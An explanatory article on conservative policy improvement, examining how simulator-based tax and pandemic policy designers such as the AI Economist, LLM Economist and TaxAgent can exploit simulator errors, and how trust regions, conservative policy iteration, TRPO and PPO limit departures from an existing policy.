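# Conservative policy improvement: keeping optimized rules close to the existing policy

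## Why an optimized policy is held close to the existing one

Conservative policy improvement uses a computer to search for a better public rule while limiting how far it may depart from the existing one. A *policy* is any rule that turns circumstances into decisions, such as a tax schedule, a set of conditions for closing schools in an epidemic, or a cut-off for releasing defendants before trial. The *existing policy*, or status quo, is the rule people live under now. A *policy designer* is a program that searches for a replacement using a *simulator*, a computer model of how people respond to rules. The limit is needed because every simulator is wrong somewhere, and a search for the highest score tends to settle on rules whose effects the simulator gets wrong.

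### How a policy designer works

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network, the planner, that learns to set income tax in a simulated economy. The simulated workers live on a small grid, where they gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. At the start of each simulated year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It can choose any rate from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The workers are also learning programs, and they adjust how much they work and trade according to what they keep after tax. At the end of the year, the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers and scores the result. One version of the score multiplies total income by a measure of equality. The planner shifts toward rates that scored well, the workers adapt again, and the process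 repeats for a billion training samples.

Nobody compares the score with a real population at any point in this loop. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their conclusions are not meant for real-world use. The designer's result is only as reliable as the simulator is for the particular rule where the search stops, which is a much stricter requirement than being accurate overall.

### Where a simulator earns its trust

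A simulator of taxpayers needs numbers for how strongly people react. The main one is the elasticity of taxable income, which Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) describe as the response of taxable income to reforms that change the marginal tax rate (the rate on the next unit earned). With an elasticity of 0.2, people report about 0.2% more income when the share they keep of that next unit rises by 1%.

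Economists estimate this from reforms that governments have carried out. The standard review, *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2012), uses the 1993 increase in the top US rate to illustrate the difficulties. *Responses of Taxable Income* (Stantcheva, 2022) gives that increase as 31% to 39.6% and lists two earlier cuts, from 70% to 50% and then from 50% to 28%. Evidence like this supports fairly direct conclusions about rates in the thirties. For a rate of 85%, the modeller has to extend the fitted curve, and the answer depends more on the curve's shape than on how taxpayers have behaved.

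Besides extrapolation, there is the problem economists now call the Lucas critique, which Lucas raised in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People base their behavior on the rules they expect to face. If the government changes the rules, people behave differently, and the regularities a modeller measured under the old rules may stop holding. A model can therefore forecast next quarter very well and still be useless for comparing policies.

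One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had treated every change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one boosts investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit assumption implies. The difference comes entirely from what firms believe about the rule. He allowed that the ratio would probably shrink if firms took longer to adjust than the one year he assumed, but the estimate is still off by a multiple.

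Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework does not suffer from the Lucas critique, since their workers relearn their behaviour whenever the taxes change. *LLM Economist* (2025), a later tax simulation with language models as the workers, claims more mildly that periodic votes on who sets the taxes mitigate the critique by letting the rules evolve with the economy. A simulated worker who re-optimizes is better than a fixed equation, and the workers in *The AI Economist* did discover a trick nobody had programmed, shifting income between years to pay less tax. But they could only discover tricks that the simulation allowed. They "cannot hide their income from the planner", so they could not have learned to evade taxes.

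Staying near the existing policy helps with both problems, because the data are dense there and people who face nearly the same rule have little reason to rethink their plans. This tends to hold but is not guaranteed. Lucas rejected the hope that behaviour always changes slowly after a policy change, since an income tax surcharge announced as temporary alters spending habits at once. Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, add that a small persistent change can disrupt a forecasting model more than a large brief one.

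### Why a strong search ends where the simulator is wrong

Write $S(p)$ for the simulated welfare of a policy $p$, $W(p)$ for its real welfare, and $E(p) = S(p) - W(p)$ for the amount by which the simulator overstates it. With $p_0$ as the existing policy,

$$W(p) - W(p_0) = [S(p) - S(p_0)] - [E(p) - E(p_0)].$$

The real gain is the simulated gain minus the growth in the error. An error of the same size everywhere cancels, so an error does harm only if it grows between the old rule and the new one. A designer that compares a billion candidates keeps the one with the largest $S$, and because $S = W + E$, it selects for overstatement as surely as for welfare. Close to the existing policy, the data keep $E$ roughly level, so there is little overstatement to select. Far from that policy, nothing constrains $E$. The result is called *exploitation*, which means simulated score gained from an error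 in the simulator, or in the score itself, with no matching gain in the world.

Improving a simulator's average accuracy does not stop an optimizer from exploiting its remaining errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be right 99% of the time and still fail on a single crucial transition, which an optimizer can learn to visit repeatedly. The usual training objective averages errors over the situations in the data, but the optimizer's result depends on the errors along the path it finds.

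*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy is better than another in reality but worse in the simulator. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the simulator ranks every policy exactly as reality does, or all the policies are equally good in reality or equally good in the simulator. The proof needs only one policy at which some small change raises real welfare and lowers simulated welfare. Any neighbourhood of that policy, however small, then contains a pair in the wrong order, so a limit on distance cannot rule out exploitation. It can still keep the loss small, provided the error does not jump, because $E$ has less room to grow.

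Some direct evidence that failures lie far from the data comes from robots rather than taxpayers. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking controllers for a four-legged robot inside simulators learned from recordings, then tested them in a separate physics model. In simulation, the controllers that failed had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than a trusted controller did. A controller that was trained in the original developers' simulator and did walk strayed 1.9 times further. The recordings contained no falls, and Singh's single-network simulators almost never predicted one, but the controllers trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes. The study covers one robot, uses only simulated data, and shows that distance accompanied failure, not that it caused it. Still, the mechanism carries over easily to taxes, because tax returns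 from years of moderate rates contain little information about how people respond to extreme rates, just as recordings of ordinary walking contain little about falling.

### A worked example: a top rate of 37%

Suppose a country's top income tax rate is 37%, and modellers have fitted a simulator to data in which the rate ranged from 30% to 45%. (The figures are invented.) They find that top earners work a little less as the rate rises, with an elasticity of 0.18, and they model no other response to the tax. In the simulator, nobody moves abroad or hides income. Each tax rate is scored by the revenue it raises from the top bracket, which contains 100 units of income at the current rate and so yields 37.

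At a rate $t$ the simulated revenue is $100\,t\,[(1-t)/0.63]^{0.18}$, which peaks at $t = 1/1.18$, or 84.7%. A designer working in whole percentage points picks 85%.

Now suppose that in the real country relocation and hiding are negligible at tax rates up to 45%, which is why they did not appear in the data. Each point above 45% removes another 1.5% of the income that would otherwise be taxable.

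| Top rate | Simulated revenue | Real revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (existing) | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| 42% | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| 50% | 48.0 | 44.4 |
| 85% | 65.6 | 26.3 |

Moving to 85% would raise revenue by more than three quarters in the simulator but cut it by more than a quarter in the actual country.

A cap of five percentage points confines the search to rates between 32% and 42%. The designer picks 42%, and revenue rises by 4.4 units in both the simulator and the country. The cap has prevented a loss of 10.7 units. But the best rate in this country is about 50%, so stopping at 42% gives up another 3.0 units. This is the *forgone gain*, the real improvement lost because the limit forbade a larger change.

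The loss from the cap could have been much bigger. If the modellers had been right that top earners would stay put and report everything, 85% would have been the best choice and the cap would have given up about 24 units. The data cannot distinguish the two countries, because the simulator fits both perfectly between 30% and 45%.

The mistake is also easy to make. In *The AI Economist*, the planner can set tax rates up to 100%, but workers cannot hide income. Stantcheva stresses in her lectures that the total response to tax rates, including avoidance, is what matters for policy, and Kleven (2022) treats evasion, avoidance and mobility as separate responses alongside the usual ones. Kleven adds that avoidance and evasion "reflect policy choices", which presumably means that their size depends on enforcement and loopholes. If so, even a careful estimate of how much income people hide would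 hold only under the enforcement in place when it was measured.

### The anchor and the limit

The cap is set relative to 37%, the *anchor*, which is the policy from which we measure departures. The optimizer must stay between 32% and 42%. This range is a *trust region*, the set of policies within a stated distance of the anchor.

A *divergence penalty* has a similar effect. The designer subtracts from the score an amount that grows as the candidate moves away from the anchor. In the tax example, with a penalty of 0.08 times the squared distance in percentage points, the search settles a little above 42%, close to where the cap would have stopped it. But a large enough overstatement by the simulator can outweigh any fixed penalty, while a cap limits the search however large the error is.

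The cap's effect depends heavily on whether the anchor moves. A *fixed anchor* stays at 37% throughout the search. A *moving anchor* shifts to the latest candidate after each step, so the next five points count from 42%, then from 47%. If the anchor moves after each simulated step, ten steps take the search to 85% and the cap has prevented nothing. If it moves only after the new rate has been in force, the simulator's error starts to show in the tax returns. At 52%, real revenue would be about a tenth below the simulated figure, and a government that noticed could stop there, with revenue still well above its level at 37%.

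### What "close" can refer to

Five percentage points measures how much the *texts* of two rules differ. Zheng and colleagues compute this sort of distance between whole lists of tax rates, but only to check whether separate training runs produced similar schedules.

A limit can also apply to the *actions* taken under the rule, such as how much people work and what they report under a tax, or how often a judge who follows a new bail rule would detain someone the old rule would have released. Or it can apply to the *situations* people end up in, such as how many households are at each income level and how many have left the country. Machine-learning papers usually combine situations and actions in an occupancy measure, which records how often each pair occurs when a policy runs over time.

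One of these distances can be large while another is zero. If the rate rises from 37% to 85% on incomes so high that nobody earns them or hopes to, the text changes by 48 points but nobody acts differently. The opposite happened in *The AI Economist*. When the rate on the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, prices and trade fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income, although neither earned nearly enough to pay that rate. A limit based only on those two workers' own tax bills would have registered no change in the rule.

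The distance between situations seems the closest of the three to what matters, because a simulator learns from records of situations and is unreliable in situations the records don't cover. Singh's figures for the robot measure this kind of distance, covering both the states the robot was in and the commands it received. But before a rule takes effect, only the simulator can supply the situations it will lead to. In the tax example, a designer that measured distance by where people live would find that a rate of 85% changes nothing, because nobody in the simulator ever emigrates. A cap on the rate itself is cruder, but anyone can check it by comparing the two tax schedules.

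## Tax schedules designed in simulation

A program that designs taxes could easily cap how far its schedule departs from current law, because two tax schedules are easy to compare. The best-known programs have no such cap. Some restrict how high a rate may go or how much it may change in a year, but these restrictions don't keep the schedule close to current law, because of the starting point they measure from and how long they last.

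### Learning on two levels

The AI Economist's planner and workers both learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts toward the ones that earned more reward. Zheng and colleagues call their version two-level because the workers' learning problem sits inside the planner's. Each time the planner changes a tax rate, the workers' best behaviour changes too. Until the workers adapt, the planner's score reflects their mistakes as much as the merits of the new tax.

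To judge the planner, Zheng and colleagues needed schedules to compare it with. One is a version of the 2018 US federal schedule for single people. Another comes from a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, and which later tax designers also use as a benchmark:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e(z)}$$

Here $\tau(z)$ is the marginal tax rate at income $z$, and $e(z)$ is the elasticity of income at that level. $G(z)$ is the weight the government puts on money held by people who earn more than $z$, relative to people in general. If it values their money as highly as anyone's, $G$ is 1 and the rate is zero. The term $a(z)$ is large when many people earn about $z$ and few earn more. A higher rate at $z$ then discourages many people and collects from few, so the formula gives a low rate there.

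The top rate given by the formula depends heavily on the elasticity. For a top bracket with $G = 0$ and $a = 1.5$ (invented values), an elasticity of 0.87 gives a top rate of 43%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 18%. Both elasticities come from the same simulated economy. Zheng and colleagues got 0.87 by the ordinary method, a regression of total income on the share of it that workers kept under a range of flat taxes. They then tried many values in the formula, trained the workers afresh under each resulting tax schedule, and found that about 3 gave the most welfare. They attributed much of the gap to interactions such as trade, because the formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax does not affect other workers' incomes.

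The comparison used the better elasticity value, which was fair to the formula, but a real government could not have found that value. Finding it meant running the whole economy under one tax system after another, and outside a simulator only the first kind of estimate is available.

In a simple economy where each worker makes a single choice and nobody trades, the planner and the formula produce nearly the same schedule, as expected. In the grid world with four workers, the planner outperforms the tuned formula by 8% on a welfare measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes, and by 12% on equality multiplied by total income. With ten workers, the margins shrink to 2% and 8.6%. The planner also outperforms the US schedule in every version of the world except one ten-worker map, where the difference on equality times income was not statistically significant.

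The winning schedule in the four-worker world is unlike any other tax in the comparison. Its highest marginal rates fall on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest rates are in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues concede that they cannot explain such schedules intuitively, so an official given one could not check it by following the reasoning behind it.

This set-up has no existing policy for the planner to stay close to. The US schedule is only a baseline for comparison, and the planner neither starts from it nor is penalized for departing from it. Each simulated year, the planner can set each bracket's rate to any of 21 values or keep the previous rate, with no extra reward for keeping it. The bracket boundaries are fixed, partly to make the result comparable with real-world schedules. This restricts the form of the tax, but a rate can still go from 0 to 100% from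 one year to the next.

### A ceiling that soon disappears

One device in the AI Economist's training resembles a limit on reform. When taxes are first introduced, the planner cannot set any rate above 10%, and this ceiling then rises gradually. Zheng and colleagues added it to help the workers learn. Early in training, most of the workers' actions take effort and earn nothing. If the planner, while experimenting, taxes away nearly all of the little they do earn, they may learn to stand still and never learn to build houses.

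The ceiling on tax rates stops rising after 27 million of the billion training steps in this phase. In the published article, Zheng and colleagues say the planner begins to optimize tax rates at roughly 30 million steps, so the ceiling seems to have been lifted before the search had properly started. The ceiling also limits how far rates can rise above zero, not how far they can move from current law. A 10% ceiling would have ruled out every US rate except the lowest.

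So the rising ceiling is a stability device. A second stabilizer in the same training comes closer to the safeguard in its mathematics, though not in its effect. The planner receives a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable its choices are. For a planner with probabilities $\pi$ over $n$ settings,

$$H(\pi) = \log n - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u),$$

where $u$ picks every setting equally often, and the KL divergence is a measure of how different two probability distributions are (the average log-ratio of their probabilities under the first). Since $\log n$ is a constant, rewarding entropy is the same as charging for distance from $u$. The AI Economist therefore does have a divergence penalty, but its anchor is a planner that sets taxes at random. The purpose is to show the workers a wide range of taxes before the planner settles on any. The penalty weakens over the first 50 million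 steps. With a distribution centred on current law in place of $u$, the same term would pull the planner toward the status quo.

The training algorithm, PPO, also discourages large changes to the planner's network in any one update. But it measures each change from the latest version of the network, so many small updates can add up to any tax schedule.

### Twenty points a year

*LLM Economist* comes closer to having an anchor, at least in its wording, since it describes its tax schedules as "anchored to the current U.S. federal brackets". But brackets are the income ranges to which the rates apply, so fixing them does not constrain the rates.

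The simulation has 100 workers. Each is a small language model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) that is given a short biography and chooses how many hours to work. The workers' skills follow a distribution fitted to US Census income data. The same model also acts as the planner. At the start of each tax year, it is given a summary of incomes, recent welfare and the best schedule so far, and outputs a change for each of the seven tax brackets. The starting schedule is either a flat tax or the US schedule.

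The program clips each change at 20 points in either direction, "to avoid unrealistically large moves and high variance". The first half of that reason sounds like the case for staying near current law. But the clip has a moving anchor, since it counts from last year's schedule. If $\tau_k$ is a bracket's rate after $k$ changes, then

$$|\tau_{k+1} - \tau_k| \le 20 \quad\text{only guarantees}\quad |\tau_k - \tau_0| \le 20k.$$

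A standard run lasts 3,000 steps and a tax year lasts 128, so the schedule can change about 23 times. Each change can move a rate by up to 20 points, so five changes are enough to take a rate from 0 to 100%. Because each bracket's rate moves separately, five changes can also turn any schedule into any other, within any minimum and maximum the simulation sets for rates. Five changes take 640 steps, about a fifth of the run.

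The difference shows up quickly for a top rate that starts at the US level of 37%:

| Tax changes so far | Possible top rates, with the 20 points counted from last year | Possible top rates, with the 20 points counted from 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17–57% | 17–57% |
| 2 | 0–77% | 17–57% |
| 3 | 0–97% | 17–57% |
| 4 | 0–100% | 17–57% |

The clip limits the pace of change, and only a rule like the one in the right-hand column would limit its distance. (*LLM Economist* gives the clip as 20 "percent", but the planner adds its changes to the rates, which makes them percentage points. If each change could instead raise a rate by no more than a fifth of itself, six changes would still carry 37% past 100%.)

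Limiting the pace of tax changes can help the planner. The workers need about 120 steps to settle after a change, and when the experimenters shortened the tax year to 8 or 16 steps, the planner reached under 65% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90% for a year of 128 steps. Smaller changes presumably help too, because the workers have less to relearn. But no real tax returns arrive between changes, because every year is simulated in the same model.

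*LLM Economist* reports that the planner's seven-bracket schedule raised simulated welfare 93% above its level under the 2024 US schedule. A grid search, which tries a set of alternative schedules and keeps the best, found one that raised welfare 114% above that level, or about a tenth more welfare than under the planner's schedule. The search began from the planner's schedule, so the difference shows how much welfare could still be gained from similar schedules. A search that began elsewhere might have found a better schedule.

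A 93% improvement from changing seven tax rates should arouse suspicion, and it probably comes partly from how this version of the simulation scores welfare. Each worker's language model chooses the worker's hours and also decides whether the worker is satisfied with the tax system. A dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility, large enough that a mismatch of one bracket cuts utility in half. For example, one simulated entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied because he keeps 68% of his next dollar and his target is 65%. If his rate rose from 32% to 36%, he would keep only 64% and could lose half his utility.

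For the one worker whose history the paper follows closely, the planner's changes eventually recovered almost all of the penalty. Some of the 93% probably comes from keeping language models on the favorable side of thresholds like the entrepreneur's, and there is little reason to think that real entrepreneurs' welfare jumps at the same places. A cap on distance from current law would protect only weakly against this kind of error, because the score can jump within a few points of current law.

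The planner's final schedule does not look extreme. It flattened the first four brackets and cut the top rate by five points, which would have been allowed even under a rule keeping rates within 20 points of the US schedule. But the planner was a weak optimizer. When the experimenters replaced Llama with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, the simulation went from 90% to 98.2% of the maximum welfare. If part of that gain came from better planning, then the small model's limitations had been restraining the optimization by accident, and upgrading the model removes that restraint.

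In another version, the simulated workers vote each year on who sets the taxes. The votes restrain the planner, but they tie the taxes to what the majority of these workers want rather than to current law. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the schedule. With three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

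### A planner with "total freedom"

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, do not even limit how fast tax rates can change. They simulate 50 households over 120 months, using language models for both the households and the government. Before each decision, the government's model receives everyone's income and wealth, the past tax rates, and past figures for productivity and equality. Its instructions are to build the society it considers best, and they include the line "You have the total freedom to adjust the rates!" The model can set each rate anywhere from 0 to 100%, in steps of one percentage point.

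In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the model made little use of this freedom. It started from the US rates, and its first change left the lowest at 10% and raised the highest from 37% to 45%. No other rate moved by more than six points. Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of real tax systems, and this may draw their proposals toward familiar schedules. If so, it acts as a kind of anchor, but nobody chose its position or strength. A different model might not show this tendency, and a prompt can counteract it. *LLM Economist*, for instance, explicitly encourages its planner to try different rates before settling on a schedule.

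Wang and colleagues score each tax system by equality multiplied by average wealth. Their planner scored about as well as the US schedule and the Saez formula for the first 40 months and higher after that. Using two other language models as the planner gave broadly similar results, although with GPT-4o the score dipped slightly after month 100. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of planner, but all the planners worked in the same simulated economy, so any errors in it would affect all of the results.

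There is some reason to worry about such errors, because this simulator and the AI Economist's give opposite results for a country with no taxes. In the AI Economist, abolishing taxes always produces the highest productivity of any system tested. In TaxAgent, it produces the lowest, along with unemployment above 10%. Different definitions of productivity (total income in the first, average wealth in the second) may explain some of the conflict. Even so, a designer would learn from the AI Economist that taxes reduce output, and from TaxAgent that output depends on them. Recent US data cannot easily show which is right, since they contain no year without a federal income tax. A designer that stayed near current rates would depend less on which simulator is right.

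### The planner with a real policy to compare

Unlike the grid world, the AI Economist team's next project had a record of what governments had actually done. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) presents a simulator of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Fifty-one learning programs represent the states and Washington, D.C., and each sets its restrictions at one of ten levels of strictness. A federal planner chooses a daily payment of up to $55 per person. The infection rate in each state depends on how strict the restrictions are, and unemployment depends on how they have changed over time.

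The team fitted the simulator to data up to November 2020 and then ran it with the policies that governments actually followed. Simulated deaths and unemployment stayed close to the real figures through April 2021, five months beyond the fitting data. This is a much better check than any of the tax simulators received, but it tests the simulator only under the existing policy. No comparable record exists for the policies the planner then proposed.

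Trott and colleagues also briefly mention the safeguard. They write that it may be desirable for real policy not to change "too often or too dramatically", such as by doubling tax rates, and that their kind of designer can easily accommodate this constraint, either through a penalty or by blocking certain actions. Their main reason is that people accept simple policies more readily, though they mention that simple policies may also be more robust. They do not connect the constraint to a simulator becoming less reliable as the policy moves away from the data.

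In their own experiment, the existing policy helps to define the goal. Each government's score is a weighted sum of a health index and an economic index,

$$F = \alpha H + (1 - \alpha) E,$$

and the team sets $\alpha$ to the value at which the policies actually followed score highest. This gives the real governments the benefit of the doubt about what they were trying to achieve. The score has no term for distance from what they did, however, and the planner's recommendations went a long way from it.

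With the default weights, federal welfare was 4.7% higher than under the real policies, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments also gained. The designed policies imposed stricter rules at the start and relaxed them sooner, with fewer deaths and somewhat higher average unemployment. They also cut direct payments by 94%, from $630 billion to an average of $35 billion. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy in the federal planner's objective, payments rose to $4.4 trillion, seven times the real amount and more than a hundred times the amount under the default weights.

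The cut in payments may well be an error. In the simulator, payments count toward a state's output and make strict rules easier for the state to bear, while the federal government pays the cost of borrowing. The economic model tracks output and employment by state, and has no individual households that could fall behind on rent or go short of food. If payments helped in ways the simulator leaves out, the planner's objective undervalued them and favored cutting them too far. A limit on how far the planner could move from the existing policy would have kept most of the payments in place until somebody had investigated the cut, but it would also have given up real savings if the simulator was right.

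Trott and colleagues tested whether the gains would survive errors in the simulator. They made unemployment and infection respond more or less strongly to restrictions, and the designed policies kept their advantage in most combinations, losing it when both responses were far from the fitted values. This is useful evidence about errors in the fitted values, but not about errors in the simulator's structure. In every combination, the simulated virus has a single variant, nobody catches it twice, and vaccination gives complete immunity. The designed policies depend on those assumptions because they relax restrictions as the numbers of recovered and vaccinated people rise.

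## Conservative policy iteration and trust regions

The clip in *LLM Economist* and the PPO training in *The AI Economist* both limit change relative to a reference point that moves. The mathematical theory behind PPO and related methods began in 2002 with an algorithm called conservative policy iteration, which comes with a proof that small enough steps always improve the policy. The proof shows why a small change is safer than a large one, but it covers only the environment in which the algorithm learns, which for a policy designer is the simulator.

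### Mixing a new rule into the old one

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an algorithm that would improve a rule at every step even with imperfect estimates. The standard method, policy iteration, estimates how good each action is under the current rule and then switches entirely to the actions that look best. This works if the estimates are exact in every situation, but if they are good only in the situations that the current rule produces, the new rule can perform worse than the current one.

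In an invented example, a government scores each year's tax policy from 0 to 1. Its existing rule charges the ordinary rate every year, which scores 0.5 regardless of the previous year's policy. A surcharge would score 0.8 after an ordinary year, because it takes taxpayers by surprise, but 0 after another surcharge, because taxpayers have arranged to avoid it. Each year counts 90% as much as the year before, so the *discount* $\gamma$ is 0.9. Kakade and Langford scale the yearly weights to add up to 1, which gives the first year a weight of 0.1 and the existing rule a value of 0.5.

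The *advantage* of an action is the change in value from taking it once and then going back to the current rule:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the value of following rule $\pi$ from situation $s$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. After an ordinary year, a surcharge has an advantage of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. After a surcharge year, its advantage is 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05. But the existing rule never levies a surcharge, so every year under it follows an ordinary one. Averaged over those years, a permanent surcharge has an advantage of 0.03, because the average doesn't include the loss after surcharge years.

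If the government switches completely, it scores 0.8 once and 0 in every later year, and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.08. The estimate of 0.03 was correct, but it described a kind of year that the new rule produces only once. Kakade and Langford express this as an exact identity. The gain from replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ is

$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{situations and actions under } \pi'}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right].$$

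The average is taken over situations that the *new* rule visits, but the estimate came from situations that the *old* rule visits. In the example, the new rule puts a weight of 0.1 on the first year and 0.9 on the rest, so the result is (0.1 × 0.03 − 0.9 × 0.05)/0.1 = −0.42, which is the loss of 0.42.

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to adopt the new rule only part of the time. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

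1. Find a rule $\pi'$ whose actions have a high average advantage in the situations that the current rule visits.
2. Estimate that average by sampling. Run the current rule, stop at a random moment, try a random action, and follow the current rule again to see what the action was worth.
3. If the estimated advantage is too small, stop.
4. Otherwise, replace the current rule with a mixture that follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ at each decision and the current rule with probability $1-\alpha$.

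A mixture here is a lottery between two rules, so the government would draw lots each year to decide whether to impose the surcharge. The value of the mixture is $0.5 + 0.3\alpha - 0.72\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of years with a surcharge. This value peaks at 0.531 when $\alpha$ is about 21%, and falls below the starting value of 0.5 once $\alpha$ passes 42%. The 2002 proof does not cover compromises such as charging half the surcharge every year, which are not mixtures in this sense.

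Step 2 requires repeatedly restarting from chosen situations to collect samples, which is easy in a simulator but impossible in a country. Kakade and Langford recommend spreading the starting points widely, because an algorithm that samples only common situations will miss improvements in rare ones. This is a problem for a designer, because simulators are usually based on the least data in rare situations. The choice of starting points also affects the guarantee, which covers the average value over those points. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that the value from the real starting point may not rise at every step.

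### How large a step the proof allows

Write $\bar A$ for the average advantage of the new rule over the situations the current rule visits, and $M$ for the size of its largest expected advantage, positive or negative, in any single situation. Kakade and Langford prove that

$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

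The gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and for small steps the possible loss grows with $\alpha^2$. The estimate is correct for the mixture's first departure from the old rule, because until then the situations are the ones the old rule would have produced. Errors arise only when the mixture departs again after an earlier departure has changed the situation, and the chance of two departures is roughly $\alpha^2$. In the surcharge example, the harm comes from two surcharges in a row.

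Since $M$ is usually unknown, Kakade and Langford replace it with the maximum reward $R$ and simplify. The best step and its guaranteed gain are then

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\bar A}{4R}, \qquad V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V(\pi) \ge \frac{\bar A^2}{8R}.$$

With a maximum reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and an average advantage of 0.2, the step is 0.1 × 0.2/4 = 0.005 and the guaranteed gain is 0.04/8, also 0.005. The two are equal only because of these particular numbers. Both the gain and the advantage are on the scaled measure, where values run from 0 to 1. Many later papers add up discounted rewards without scaling, so values run from 0 to 10. On that scale, the advantage in this example is 2 and the gain is 0.05. Putting the unscaled advantage of 2 into the formula would make the step ten times too large.

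This method is very cautious. An advantage of 0.2 is large, since using the new rule once is worth two full periods of the maximum reward, yet the new rule makes only one decision in 200. At one decision in 100, the simplified guarantee is already zero. For a full switch, the complete bound is 2 − 18 = −16 on a scale 1 unit long, so it rules out no possible outcome.

The surcharge example shows how much improvement such caution can give up. With an average advantage of 0.03, the formula allows a surcharge in about one year out of 1,330, while the best mixture has one in roughly every five. The guaranteed gain is about 0.0001, compared with an available gain of 0.031. Most of the gap comes from using $R$ in place of $M$. If the government knew that no situation had an advantage larger than 0.05 in size, the bound would support a surcharge in about 2% of years. But to know that, it would need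 to know what happens after two surcharges in a row, which it can't observe under the existing rule.

Kakade and Langford state that a two-situation problem can be built in which the bound is exact for every $\alpha$, though they don't give the example. Better algebra alone therefore cannot justify a larger safe step, which would require knowing more about the problem.

Small steps also mean many rounds. When the maximum reward is 1, the algorithm may need up to 7,200 rounds to reach a rule that no alternative beats by an average advantage of 0.2 or more. In *Conservative and Greedy Approaches to Classification-Based Policy Iteration* (2012), Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric compare it with a method that switches fully to the new policy each round. They report that the conservative method needs more rounds and samples for the same accuracy, and may still end with a policy no better than the other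 method's.

### From mixtures to trust regions

Mixtures are awkward to use, because the algorithm has to keep every rule it has ever mixed in. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any rule that chooses actions with some probability. They replaced $\alpha$ with a measure of how far apart the two rules are in the situation where they differ most. Using KL divergence, and unscaled values, their result is

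$$V(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $L_\pi(\pi')$ estimates the new rule's value assuming it meets the same situations as the old one, and $M$ is the largest advantage of any single action. If an algorithm maximizes the right-hand side at every round, the true value cannot fall.

The penalty $C$ is 360 times $M$ at a discount of 0.9, and 39,600 times $M$ at 0.99. Schulman and colleagues say that steps under this penalty would be very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from the proof by capping the divergence instead of penalizing it. The cap applies to the average divergence over visited situations, because checking every situation is impractical. In their robot experiments, the cap was 0.01. At a discount of 0.9, the theorem's penalty for a step that uses the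 whole cap is at least 3.6 times $M$, while the estimated gain cannot exceed 2 times $M$, so the proof cannot guarantee that any step that large improves the policy.

In practice the larger steps worked well. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and it usually improved from round to round. A closely related method with a fixed penalty in place of the cap never learned to hop or walk forward. Schulman and colleagues could cap the largest divergence only on the simple task of balancing a pole, where this stricter cap gave similar results but somewhat slower learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a limit on how much worse a step under the average cap can make the policy, but it did not guarantee an improvement.

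PPO (2017) simplifies this further. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that PPO drops the cap and changes the score so that the optimizer gains little by moving far from the old rule. The score compares each action's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a set band. If the old rule took an action 20% of the time and the band is a fifth either way, the score stops rewarding an increase beyond 24%. This discourages large changes without forbidding them. Merdivan, Hanke and Geist, in *Modified Actor-Critics*, call TRPO and PPO "fundamentally variations of conservative policy iteration". *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the 2015 bound.

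### Giving up the proof, and repairing it

Researchers long borrowed the idea of conservative policy iteration but rarely ran the algorithm itself. In *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020) say that nobody had combined it with neural networks. Their version uses one network to estimate values and another to imitate the mixture of old and new rules, so it doesn't need to store the old ones. It also learns from data from earlier versions of the policy, although the original proof requires samples from the current one. They acknowledge that the original guarantees no longer hold.

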